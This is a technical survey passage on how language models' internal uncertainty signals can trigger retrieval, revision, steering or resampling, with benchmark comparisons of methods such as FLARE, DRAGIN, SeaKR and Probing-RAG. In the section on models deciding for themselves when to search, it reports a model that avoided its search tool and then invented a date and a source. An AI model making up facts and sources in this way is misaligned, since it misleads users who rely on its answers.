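A program can also apply the choice to pieces of text much shorter than a reasoning step. *Look Before You Leap: A Lookahead Reasoning Quality Gate for Speculative Decoding*, by Kingetsu, Yokoo and colleagues, has the model draft four possible continuations of ten tokens each. The gate scores every opening portion of each draft, from one token to ten, keeps the longest portion that passes a threshold, and has the model draft again from there. Rejected tokens never become part of the solution, so they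 don't have to be deleted as they would in backtracking.

The gate has no trained probe. It averages the hidden states of the drafted tokens at each layer and measures how that average changes on its way through the model. M_l is the distance it moves from layer l to the next, A_l is the angle by which it turns, and Z is the distance between its first and last positions. With L layers, the score is √(C² + D²), where

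C = (1/L) · Σ (M_l / Z) · cos A_l

D = (1/L) · Σ (M_l / Z) · sin A_l

Earlier work had linked smooth paths through the layers to coherent reasoning.

The researchers used 50 unlabeled prompts to set the threshold so that about 80% of scores on those prompts would pass. This fixes how often the gate accepts text without ensuring that the text is correct, and they found only a weak link between acceptance and correctness.

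They compared the gate with majority voting over four attempts, which they judged to need about the same number of tokens. Three of the tests used the first 100 problems of a benchmark. With Qwen3-8B, the gate scored 98.0% on grade-school maths, 92.0% on MATH-500 and 61.0% on GPQA-Diamond, while voting scored 97.2%, 91.5% and 58.3%. The first two differences are each less than one problem in 100. The gate was also 2.6 to 7.9 times as fast.

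Voting was more accurate on harder problems. Qwen3-8B solved 77.8% of the 2024 AIME problems with the gate and 80.3% with voting. Qwen3-32B solved 70.6% of the 2025 problems with the gate and 83.3% with voting. The researchers suggest that trying several strategies helps on the hardest competition problems. Voting over complete attempts can do that, while a gate that looks ten tokens ahead still produces a single solution.

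## When does an internal signal send the model to look something up?

Sampling is little help when the model lacks a fact, because it can only choose among things the model can write. If the baker's model uses 12 ounces to the pound in nine attempts out of ten, voting over more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and a rewritten step will probably repeat the mistake. If a model doesn't favor any one figure, it may give a different one each time, with nothing to show which is right.

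Retrieval can supply a fact the model doesn't know by adding passages from a search engine to the model's input. The trigger doesn't have to locate the faulty step. It also matters less if the signal mostly reflects the question rather than the particular attempt, because the fact will usually be missing from every attempt.

A search may not help even when the model doubts its answer. The error may be in the arithmetic, or the search may return nothing useful. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, for interventions in general, the chance of failure matters less than whether acting differently now would change the outcome. Most of the triggers below estimate only the chance of failure.

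### Searching when a token looks doubtful

FLARE, an early method, uses token probabilities to decide when to search. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had a GPT-3.5 model draft its next sentence without documents. If every token in the draft had a probability of at least θ, the program kept the sentence. Otherwise it ran a search, placed the retrieved passages before the question, and had the model write the sentence again. Raising θ makes the program search more often, from never at 0 to every sentence at 1.

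The draft also supplies the query, because it shows what the model is about to write. If the draft is wrong, the search may return passages about the wrong thing. For example, Joe Biden attended the University of Delaware, but a search for "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" may return passages about Pennsylvania. FLARE therefore removes the low-probability tokens from the query, or has another model write a question that the doubtful phrase would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

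A token can have a low probability even when the model has learned the relevant fact, because there may be several ways to word it. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this objection to token entropy, which doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from ordinary randomness.

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the trigger more selective in *DRAGIN*. Their method weights each token's uncertainty by the attention between it and later tokens, and ignores common function words. Uncertainty about a date that the rest of the answer relies on is therefore more likely to trigger a lookup than uncertainty about a word like "the".

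DRAGIN also uses attention weights to choose words for its query from anywhere in the text. If uncertainty about the year in "he was born in 1929" triggers a lookup, the person's name may be several sentences back, and a query built only from the latest sentence would miss it.

### SeaKR step by step

SeaKR replaces token probabilities with a measure of how much the model's hidden states vary between samples. It needs no labelled examples to train a probe, although the researchers did use some questions to set the threshold. With Llama-2-7B-chat, it works as follows:

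1. The program gives the model the question and the reasoning so far, and samples 20 continuations.
2. It takes the middle layer's hidden state at the end of each continuation and computes an uncertainty score, U, from the 20 vectors.
3. If U is above −6, it drafts the next step, removes the low-probability tokens and uses the rest as a query.
4. The search engine returns three passages. The program computes U again with each passage in the input and keeps the passage that gives the lowest score.
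5. The model writes the step, and the cycle repeats until it is ready to answer or reaches the search limit.
6. The model answers in two ways, once from its reasoning steps and once by reasoning afresh from the collected passages. The program keeps the answer with the lower uncertainty.

The score comes from a table of dot products called a Gram matrix, G. The entry in row i and column j is hᵢ · hⱼ, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two continuations. Apart from scaling, the score is

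U = log det(G + αI)

where det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive constant. The paper describes the score simply as a determinant, but the values it reports are negative, which implies a logarithm.

For two vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them, the determinant of G is 1 − cos²θ, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The constant α keeps the logarithm finite. With α at 0.001, U is about −6.2 for identical vectors and about 0 for perpendicular ones. With 20 vectors, U is likewise low when the continuations end in similar states and high when the states spread out. The hope is that different wordings of the same answer will end in similar states.

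In one SeaKR example, the question is whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. The model drafted a birth date of 7 July 1929 for Jodorowsky, and U was −4.4, so SeaKR ran a search. The top passage was about one of Jodorowsky's unmade films and left U at −4.37. The second gave the correct date, 17 February 1929, and lowered U to −4.91, so SeaKR kept it.

The ranking worked, but the correction didn't change the answer. Saville died at 86, and Jodorowsky, who was still alive according to the passage, had already passed that age on either date. The trigger can detect doubt about a fact even when the answer doesn't depend on that fact.

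The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The first three datasets contain questions that require several facts:

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | IIRC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no search | 22.3 | 27.5 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 48.6 | 13.6 |
| IRCoT, which searches at every step | 26.5 | 30.4 | 21.6 | not run | not run | not run |
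| FLARE | 21.3 | 22.1 | 16.4 | 35.9 | 60.3 | 28.3 |
| DRAGIN | 30.0 | 34.2 | 22.9 | 33.2 | 62.3 | 28.7 |
| SeaKR | 36.0 | 39.7 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 63.1 | 36.5 |

SeaKR has a clear lead on three of the six datasets. To find out why, the researchers removed or replaced one component at a time, using samples of 500 questions per dataset:

| Version | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
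| Full SeaKR | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Search at every step | 35.7 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Use the search engine's first passage | 35.0 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| Measure uncertainty from token entropy | 36.0 | 37.5 | 34.8 |
| Ask the model whether it knows enough | 33.9 | 37.3 | 34.2 |
| Always answer from the reasoning steps | 35.9 | 36.3 | not applicable |
| Always answer from the passages | 37.0 | 37.2 | not applicable |

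In SeaKR, deciding when to search added between 0.3 and 2.1 points, and choosing among passages added between 1.1 and 2.8. Some of these differences are too small to trust with 500 questions. The version of SeaKR that searched at every step scored 35.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with DRAGIN's 30.0 on the larger set, so most of SeaKR's lead there must come from something other than its trigger. *SeaKR* concludes that using the retrieved text well matters more than deciding when to retrieve it.

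### Classifiers trained for the decision

A trained probe can avoid the repeated sampling. The simplest design reads the hidden state before the model has written anything. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained four one-layer classifiers on the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the input. Their system, UAR, applies them in order:

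- If the user asks for a search, it searches.
- If the request doesn't call for facts, it answers directly.
- If the facts change over time, it searches.
- For other factual questions, it searches only if the model seems not to know the answer.

To train the last classifier, the researchers sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and labelled the question as known only if all ten were right. On balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%, this classifier reached 72.6% accuracy with Llama-2-7B-chat. The other three each exceeded 98%, but they can rely largely on the wording of the request. Fine-tuning the entire language model as the last classifier raised its accuracy only to 75.7%, so a more powerful classifier would help little.

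The table shows the 7B model's accuracy, in per cent, on six tasks:

| Task | Never search | Always search | UAR | UAR's search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 26.9 | 23.7 | 26.9 | 0.1% |
| DROP, reasoning about a given text | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 49.7% |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 50.1% |
| WebQuestions | 59.8 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 25.0% |
| TAQA, facts that change | 16.4 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 99.7% |
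| FreshQA, many facts that change | 35.6 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 78.5% |

UAR averaged 50.5%, compared with 49.2% for always searching. A system that recognised only the type of task, and either always or never searched on each type depending on which worked better, would have averaged 52.2%. On TriviaQA, UAR matched always searching with half the searches, and on WebQuestions it slightly beat both always and never searching. Its main failure was on DROP, where it searched on half the questions even though the input already contained the text needed to answer them. With the 13B model, that rate fell to 3.7%.

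A probe can also run after the model has tried to answer. In *Probing-RAG*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2024) had Gemma-2B write its reasoning and an answer, then averaged the hidden states over all those tokens. The probe consisted of small networks on every second layer, starting at the sixth of 18, which scored these averages. If the combined score indicated a wrong answer, the program searched using the question, reasoning and answer as the query. The model then tried again, and the probe scored the new attempt.

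The probe's training set had 26,060 attempts, half right and half wrong, with some written from documents and some from memory. The labels recorded whether each answer was right, not whether a search would fix it, so an attempt that stayed wrong after a search still trained the probe to trigger another search. A limit on the number of rounds prevents endless searching.

Individual probes were right about 70% of the time. Across five datasets of 500 questions each, Gemma's average accuracy was 35.8% with Probing-RAG, 29.2% without search and 27.4% when it always searched once. DRAGIN reached 25.1% and FLARE 21.3%. Probing-RAG's advantage over DRAGIN nearly disappeared when only exact matches with the reference answer counted, with scores of 22.8% and 22.4%. DRAGIN wrote much shorter answers, which helps on exact match and probably hurts on the looser accuracy measure.

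Probing-RAG still scored 34.5% on the looser measure when trained on only 1,000 examples, so it doesn't need a large labelled set. The experiments cover only Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. With Mistral, Probing-RAG's lead over always searching once was smaller, at 34.7% against 32.4%.

*CtrlA* uses a direction in hidden-state space instead of a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. To find this direction, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran Mistral-7B on statements twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be a confident person and once after an instruction to pretend to be an unconfident one. They subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first and took the main direction of the differences at each layer.

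As the model writes, the program measures how far each token's hidden state points along this direction and averages the result over the layers. If a new content word scores below a threshold, the program runs a search. The query combines the original question with the draft without its low-scoring new words. Alternatively, the model writes its own query to check the draft.

Liu and colleagues prefer this signal to output probabilities because a model can give high probability to the words "I don't know" when it needs to search. They also steer the model towards honesty, using a second direction derived from Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, so that it is less likely to make up a plausible answer when it doesn't know the real one. The confidence direction can still miss a false belief that the model holds firmly.

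### Missing facts and conflicting ones

*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes separating two causes of a model's uncertainty. The model may have seen too little about a fact, or it may have seen several competing versions. It would search in the first case, and reason longer or vote over several attempts in the second.

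In their football examples, the training data may barely mention the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, so more thinking is unlikely to produce the name. The data may mention four recent Chelsea coaches many times each, so a model that lists them with their dates has a chance of picking the latest.

The proposal uses two probes that read hidden states in a single pass. One would predict how often a fact appears in the training data, and the other would predict the entropy of the fact's competing versions. For example, the entropy is 0 if the data names only one coach and about 1.39 if it names four equally often.

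The researchers haven't yet tested these probes or the choice between searching and reasoning. Their preliminary experiment instead used two existing entropy measures to decide when Llama-2-7B-chat should search on Natural Questions. The better one, which measures disagreement in meaning between sampled answers, improved the result by 5.9% over never searching and 3.3% over always searching. This supports selective search in general.

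To label the training examples, researchers need to count facts in the model's training data, but many developers don't release that data. The rule is also weak when facts change, as the Chelsea example shows. Reasoning might identify the latest coach in the training data, but it can't reveal that the club has since hired someone else. UAR would treat the question as time-sensitive and search.

### A comparison of 35 methods

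*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight recent retrieval systems with 27 general measures of uncertainty. The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single search engine, and 500 questions from each of six datasets. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.

The table shows one dataset of simple questions and one of questions that combine several facts. Calls and searches are averages per question:

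| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy | Model calls | Searches | 2WikiMultihopQA: accuracy | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 31.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 37.4% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| IRCoT | 47.8% | 2.7 | 2.70 | 45.4% | 4.4 | 4.38 |
| FLARE | 45.0% | 3.1 | 2.07 | 42.4% | 3.9 | 2.85 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 4.5 | 2.24 | 45.6% | 5.8 | 2.92 |
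| SeaKR | 40.6% | 14.6 | 1.00 | 39.8% | 12.3 | 2.44 |
| Highest token entropy | 50.6% | 1.7 | 0.73 | 37.6% | 2.0 | 0.95 |

On simple questions, a simple entropy threshold did at least as well as the elaborate systems, with far fewer model calls. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which has complex questions, DRAGIN scored 45.6% and the best of the five leading simple measures scored 38.4%. Moskvoretskii and colleagues understate this gap when they conclude that simple measures are also comparable on complex questions. The simple measures trigger at most one search, while the stronger systems search again after each new fact. But DRAGIN's more selective trigger barely improved on IRCoT, which searches until it has an answer.

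The call counts also favour some of the simple measures, because they seem to leave out the sampled answers that several of these measures compare. The reported totals for those measures equal one call plus one more for each search. Token entropy is computed from a single answer, so its count isn't affected.

To test the triggers directly, the researchers checked how well each score predicted whether the model could answer without documents. The table gives the AUROCs:

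| Signal | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Average token entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

SeaKR's hidden-state score was the best of the three on simple questions, but it was worse than chance on 2WikiMultihopQA. DRAGIN answered more questions correctly on that dataset than any other method, although its trigger was close to chance. This suggests that its accuracy comes from searching repeatedly rather than from searching at the right moments.

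Other measures based on internal states also tended to rank below token entropy and comparisons of sampled answers in both accuracy and AUROC. They triggered fewer searches, apparently because they were overconfident. When the researchers used a trigger on a dataset it wasn't trained on, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the trigger became noticeably worse at detecting what knowledge the model had and tended to start more searches. These results all come from one 8B model, and the study didn't include UAR, CtrlA or Probing-RAG.

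Searching less often may also reduce accuracy. Dhole (2025), in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, tested triggers based on disagreement between sampled answers on 2WikiMultihopQA. In three runs on 75 questions, searching at every step used 4.6 searches per question and gave an F1 score of 0.581, while the best trigger used 2.2 searches and scored 0.561. In an earlier run on about 25 questions, the same trigger scored higher than searching at every step (0.605 against 0.538), so these samples are too small to show whether selective search reduces accuracy.

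### When a search makes things worse

A needless search delays the answer and lengthens the model's input. These studies mostly count searches instead of measuring time. In Baek and colleagues' test with Gemma-2B, DRAGIN averaged 5.4 searches per question, FLARE 2.1 and Probing-RAG 0.8. DRAGIN searched eight times when asked which sport Ezzard Charles was a champion in, although the model could already give the correct answer, boxing.

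The larger risk is that an irrelevant or misleading passage turns a right answer wrong. Baek and colleagues measured this on questions that Gemma could answer without documents. The table gives the share it then got wrong:

| Dataset | One search every time | DRAGIN | Probing-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 26.2% | 24.8% | 9.4% |
| Natural Questions | 24.0% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| TriviaQA | 18.0% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
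| MuSiQue | 29.6% | 22.2% | 3.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 15.0% | 30.2% | 3.4% |

Probing-RAG did less damage largely because it searched less. A program that never searched would score a perfect 0% here, so a fair comparison must also count the answers that searching corrects.

We can roughly estimate how many answers searching broke and corrected by applying the rates to the main results. On Natural Questions, Gemma's accuracy was 24.6% without search and 26.0% with one search every time. If searching broke 24% of the right answers, that lowered accuracy by about 6 points, so searching must have added about 7 by correcting wrong answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 38.8%, which implies a loss of about 8 points and a gain of less than 2. Searching can therefore break many right answers even when overall accuracy changes little, and a better trigger might avoid this.

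Llama-3.1-8B shows a milder form of the same pattern. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, it answered 63.6% of TriviaQA questions and 17.6% of SQuAD questions correctly without searching. Always searching lowered its TriviaQA accuracy to 61.0% but raised its SQuAD accuracy to 31.2%. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) likewise finds that searching lowers accuracy when the model's uncertainty is low, and that searching helps more at the same uncertainty threshold when the search engine is more accurate.

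Searching doesn't always reduce the model's uncertainty either. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) studies Qwen3-8B as a judge of whether answers are correct. Retrieved passages raised its uncertainty on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the dataset. This was most common on HotpotQA and an open version of Natural Questions, where passages were only partly relevant or sources conflicted. The system therefore checks uncertainty again after the search and declines to judge if it is still too high.

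### Models that decide for themselves when to search

Many newer models can call a search engine without an outside program triggering it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models often search when it doesn't improve the answer, especially complex reasoning models and deep-research systems. Poor search results made this over-searching worse, and it grew over the course of a conversation. Search generally improved accuracy on questions that have an answer, but it made models less likely to decline questions that don't.

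Training may be one cause of unnecessary searches. In *SAAS* (2026), researchers trained a search model with rewards based on the final answer. The model learned to search by default, even for facts it already knew, and the measure of redundant search steps rose to about 50%. A reward for the right answer alone does not penalize unnecessary searches. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) proposes crediting a search only for the reliability that its evidence adds. That added reliability is closer to what a retrieval trigger should predict than the right-or-wrong labels used in Probing-RAG.

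Many searches can also mean the model isn't finding what it needs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents on the same questions. Where they disagreed, the correct agents made 14 fewer searches on average, and their recall of the relevant documents was 54 percentage points higher. A signal that prompts another search may therefore do little unless the query also changes.

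A model's search queries often come from its own guesses. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), more than half of each model's queries used information that first appeared in its own reasoning, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds. Models sometimes found the right evidence but failed to use it. When the researchers blocked the supporting evidence, models could do worse by searching than by answering from memory.

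Models also skip searches they need. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was asked about a recent event, wrote that it was unsure, argued against using the search tool and then invented a date and a source. An outside trigger could have forced a search at that point without a probe, because the model had already stated its doubt in the text.

*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) adds such a trigger to reasoning models. Its system scores each reasoning step with a weighted combination of three signals, including the model's stated uncertainty and the entropy of the search engine's scores for candidate documents. The researchers chose the weights so that the score would track the benefit of searching. On MuSiQue, the system reached an F1 score of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question, while IRCoT reached 65.4% with 3.4 searches.

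They ruled out methods that multiply generation because the reasoning traces already ran to 12,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, SeaKR's 20 samples per decision would be hard to run. A probe on the existing hidden states would take much less compute, but one trained to judge reasoning may not detect a missing fact. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), a hidden-state pattern that separated right from wrong traces was strongest on reasoning tasks and weaker on tasks that mainly required recalling facts.

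## Once an error is flagged, does another attempt fix it?

A search gives the model new information, but most other responses to a flagged error have the same model try again without any. Researchers disagree about whether that helps. Some think the probe only needs to detect the error, because a new attempt can fix it. Others think the probe can detect the error but can't help fix it, because the model makes the new attempt with the same faulty computation as the first.

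*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Yuan, Su and colleagues, argues for the second view, comparing the probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. The comparison is also compatible with the first view, since a doctor can use a thermometer to decide when to give medicine. A probe is useful as a trigger if some method fixes the errors it finds, and results differ a lot between methods.

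### Asking the model to revise

Yuan and colleagues trained a linear probe on 100 competition maths problems, using the hidden state at the last token of each finished solution. On 200 other problems, it predicted which of Qwen2.5-3B's answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. The other four held-out results ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. When asked to rate their own confidence out of 5, the models gave wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and right ones 4.87.

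The researchers then prompted two models to revise their answers:

| Strategy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 60% | 70% |
| Revise every answer | 57% | 67% |
| Let the probe choose between two answers | 60% | 70% |
| Revise only the wrong answers | 61% | 71% |

The last row uses a perfect trigger, which never flags a right answer. Even so, the 3B model corrected only about one in 40 of its wrong answers. The paper's tests used 100 to 200 problems, so a one-point gain is one or two problems.

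The table has no row for revising only when the probe flags an error, which is the method the researchers set out to test. But the one-point gain from the perfect trigger is a rough upper limit, since a real probe would miss some errors and flag some right answers. The weak part of this kind of retry is therefore the revision rather than the probe.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), self-revision lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 1,273 medical exam questions from 68.9% to 63.0%. The model criticised and refined its own answers, correcting 133 wrong ones but changing 208 right ones to wrong. Because it revised every answer, a trigger that reliably flagged wrong answers would have prevented many of these new errors.

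In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tried a more elaborate revision method. A "student" model pauses during its solution and writes several questions about a step. A probe reads the hidden state before and after each question and predicts how often the student will reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the program sends the question with the highest prediction to a "teacher", and the student rewrites the step using the teacher's reply. In most tests, the teacher was the same model as the student and had the same information.

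In the most selective version, the probe checked only the steps that a process reward model scored poorly. This version intervened in 539 cases, of which 51.4% were wrong at baseline, compared with about a fifth without selection, so the trigger did find errors. But the interventions raised accuracy in these cases by only 0.22 percentage points. Averaged over the groups in the paper, accuracy rose by about 7.4 points in cases that started out wrong and fell by about the same amount in cases that started out right.

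The largest changes came where the model had been most consistent. After the intervention, accuracy fell by 13.8 points on problems where all five baseline attempts were right and rose by 19.3 points where all five gave the same wrong answer, though there were only 28 cases of the second kind. Some of this would happen without any questions, because a problem the model got right every time can only stay the same or get worse on new attempts. A control that rewrote the same steps without asking anything would show how much of the change comes from the questions.

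The teacher's replies help explain the poor results. Luo and colleagues searched them for typical phrases and found that the teacher confirmed the student's step in about a quarter of cases and corrected it in 3% to 6%. Most replies did neither clearly. A teacher with the same weights as the student often makes the same mistake.

### Writing doubt into the text

A program can also pass an alarm to the model as a confidence rating. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four models write such ratings after every step of their solutions. The models' own ratings still averaged between 95% and 99.9% at the first wrong step. Among steps at the same position in the solution, the ratings separated right from wrong little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56.

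Theron then replaced the ratings. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step in each solution. The program cut the solution just after that step, inserted a rating of 10%, 50% or 95%, and had the model continue from there eight times. In another condition, it kept the original rating and added a note that the step contained an error. Some prompts also included an instruction for the model to re-examine its work whenever the rating was below 50%.

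The inserted ratings were fixed values, not readings from a probe. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to doubt when something else has already located the error. Theron ran the same test on right reasoning, to see how often a false alarm would spoil it. All figures are percentages:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, 95% rating | 21.2 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
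| Errors corrected, 10% rating | 27.5 | 20.8 | 8.4 | 24.5 |
| Errors corrected, 10% rating and instruction | 38.0 | 32.5 | 9.4 | 38.5 |
| Errors corrected, written warning | 37.0 | 35.2 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| Right reasoning kept, 95% rating and instruction | 89.8 | 76.2 | 69.3 | 90.3 |
| Right reasoning kept, 10% rating and instruction | 84.0 | 53.4 | 58.3 | 81.2 |

A low rating helped all four models to correct errors, although it didn't tell them what was wrong. It also made them abandon right reasoning. If a low rating corrects an extra share g of errors and spoils an extra share d of right cases, the program gains only when the share of its alarms that are correct exceeds

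d / (g + d)

With the instruction, the break-even point was 20.5% for Phi-4, 27.7% for Qwen, 58.9% for Llama and 81.4% for Mistral. The same alarm could therefore help one model and harm another. The Phi-4 figure is the least certain because its errors came from only 25 problems.

These correction rates are much higher than the one in 40 that Yuan and colleagues found. Theron's models had an easier task. They received the exact location of the error, they had not yet built later steps on it, and each model worked only on problems it solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. Yuan and colleagues' models had to revise finished solutions, including solutions to problems they could rarely or never solve.

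### When researchers plant the error

Goel and colleagues generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps from templates and replaced one earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong value, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups. It also worked on kinds of error it hadn't been trained on.

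The same probe couldn't predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). Goel and colleagues conclude that detecting an error and predicting failure are separate abilities.

That conclusion is plausible, but this test is weak. The probe had learned to recognise corruption, so it gave nearly every corrupted conversation a high score, which left little difference between scores to rank them by. A case counted as a failure only if the model solved the clean version and missed the corrupted one. The models solved fewer than a third of the clean problems, so few cases could count as failures, and in many of the others the model got the problem wrong with or without the corruption.

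A probe trained to predict failure can do better. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a linear probe uses the hidden state at the end of a corrupted prompt to predict whether the model will miss the right answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.75 to 0.80 across five models. Some of this performance may come from detecting how badly each prompt was corrupted, because the test pooled several levels of corruption.

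Goel and colleagues compared three responses to an alarm, with at most three interventions per problem. They added an instruction to recheck, regenerated the step before the flagged one, or used branch-and-pick, in which the probe chooses among four new versions of the flagged step. The table adds up their results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted problems:

| Response | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|
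| Recheck instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the earlier step | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |

The recheck instruction didn't correct any wrong answers or break any right ones. According to the paper's abstract, it breaks right answers at about the rate it corrects wrong ones, but this is true only because both counts are zero.

Regenerating the earlier step had the largest net gain. It corrected 21 answers and broke 16, but that difference of five could easily be chance. The 16 may also be most of the answers that were originally right. If the model was about as accurate on these 65 problems as elsewhere in the study, it originally got at most about 20 of them right.

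Branch-and-pick looks safer. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fixed four cases and broke none. The numbers are again tiny, and four changes would all go the same way one time in eight by chance. Generation also took roughly ten times as much compute. Every problem in the table contained an error, so these counts don't include the damage that false alarms would do to problems without errors.

After the program regenerated the earlier step, the probe flagged 32% to 39% of the problems, down from 96% to 100%, but accuracy didn't improve correspondingly. So a program that retries until the probe's score drops could stop at a wrong answer.

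The effects also varied by type of error. When the planted answer had the wrong unit, regenerating the earlier step fixed seven cases and broke one. When the planted answer confused a percentage with its complement, such as 30% with 70%, regenerating fixed two and broke four. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing how to respond based on the type of error. That would need a classifier they don't have, and the differences between types are based on only 9 to 16 problems each.

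Planted errors are also easier to notice than a model's own. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions and then judged whether its answers were right. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its sensitivity (the distance, in standard deviations, between its judgements of right and wrong answers) was 1.67. When it judged wrong answers it hadn't written, its sensitivity was 2.57 for plausible ones and 5.08 for unrelated ones.

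Planted errors may also be easier to repair. In the baker's problem, a researcher might replace 96 ounces with 97. The model would probably write 96 on a retry, because nothing in its own computation favours 97. But if the model wrote 72 because it treats a pound as 12 ounces, it will probably write 72 again. Success on planted errors is therefore likely to overstate how well retries work on the model's own errors.

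### Editing the hidden states

Steering away from the probe's error direction did little to improve the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' models. The largest gain was 4 points, for the 7B model at the highest steering strength, but the same strength lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.

Liu tested the idea more thoroughly, with 29 versions that varied the vector, the layers and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy on the medical questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Another version, which pushed every answer along the general direction from wrong to right, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the model's answers in the versions that Liu examined closely, but it corrected no more answers than it made wrong.

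Liu suggests that the error signal overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer at all. Removing the signal's direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. A small network trained to edit the states did somewhat better than a fixed vector, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

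Liu also tested steering only when a probe flagged an error, and found no significant gain on 300 questions. The large improvement reported for Latent Phase-Shift Rollback, which steers after deleting a token, is therefore an exception, and it is hard to rely on because the paper's figures conflict.

The hidden states of a failed solution may still contain the information the model needs to reach the right answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies individual hidden states from a written solution into another run of the model. For almost every grade-school problem, including those the written solution got wrong, at least one copy led to the right answer. Random vectors of the same size reproduced only 20.7% of these successes. But the paper tried many copies per problem and counted one success as enough, and a program without the correct answer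 couldn't identify which copy had worked.

### Drawing fresh attempts

A fresh attempt, unlike a revision, starts without the old reasoning in its context. The model's weights are the same, but sampling can produce different reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues drew up to 12 fresh solutions per problem, and Liu drew 10. The table shows accuracy when the program picks one solution by probe score, takes a majority vote, or picks perfectly:

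| | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 60% | 70% | 65.3% |
| Probe picks | 62% | 70% | 70.7% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% | 72.7% |
| Perfect pick | 88% | 91% | 94.2% |

Yuan and colleagues present the maths results as evidence that the error signal can't improve reasoning, because the probe loses to a vote. The same results weaken their claim that a new attempt repeats the old mistake. For the 3B model, fresh attempts included a right answer to at least 28 of every 40 problems that the single answer got wrong. (The medical figure for a perfect pick is less impressive, because ten guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option.)

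If a perfect trigger had started a vote over 12 fresh attempts instead of asking for a revision, the program would have kept every correct first answer. The 3B model would then have scored at least 75%, compared with 61% for revision. This assumes that both tests used the same problems, as their identical baselines suggest. A real probe would gain less than a perfect trigger.

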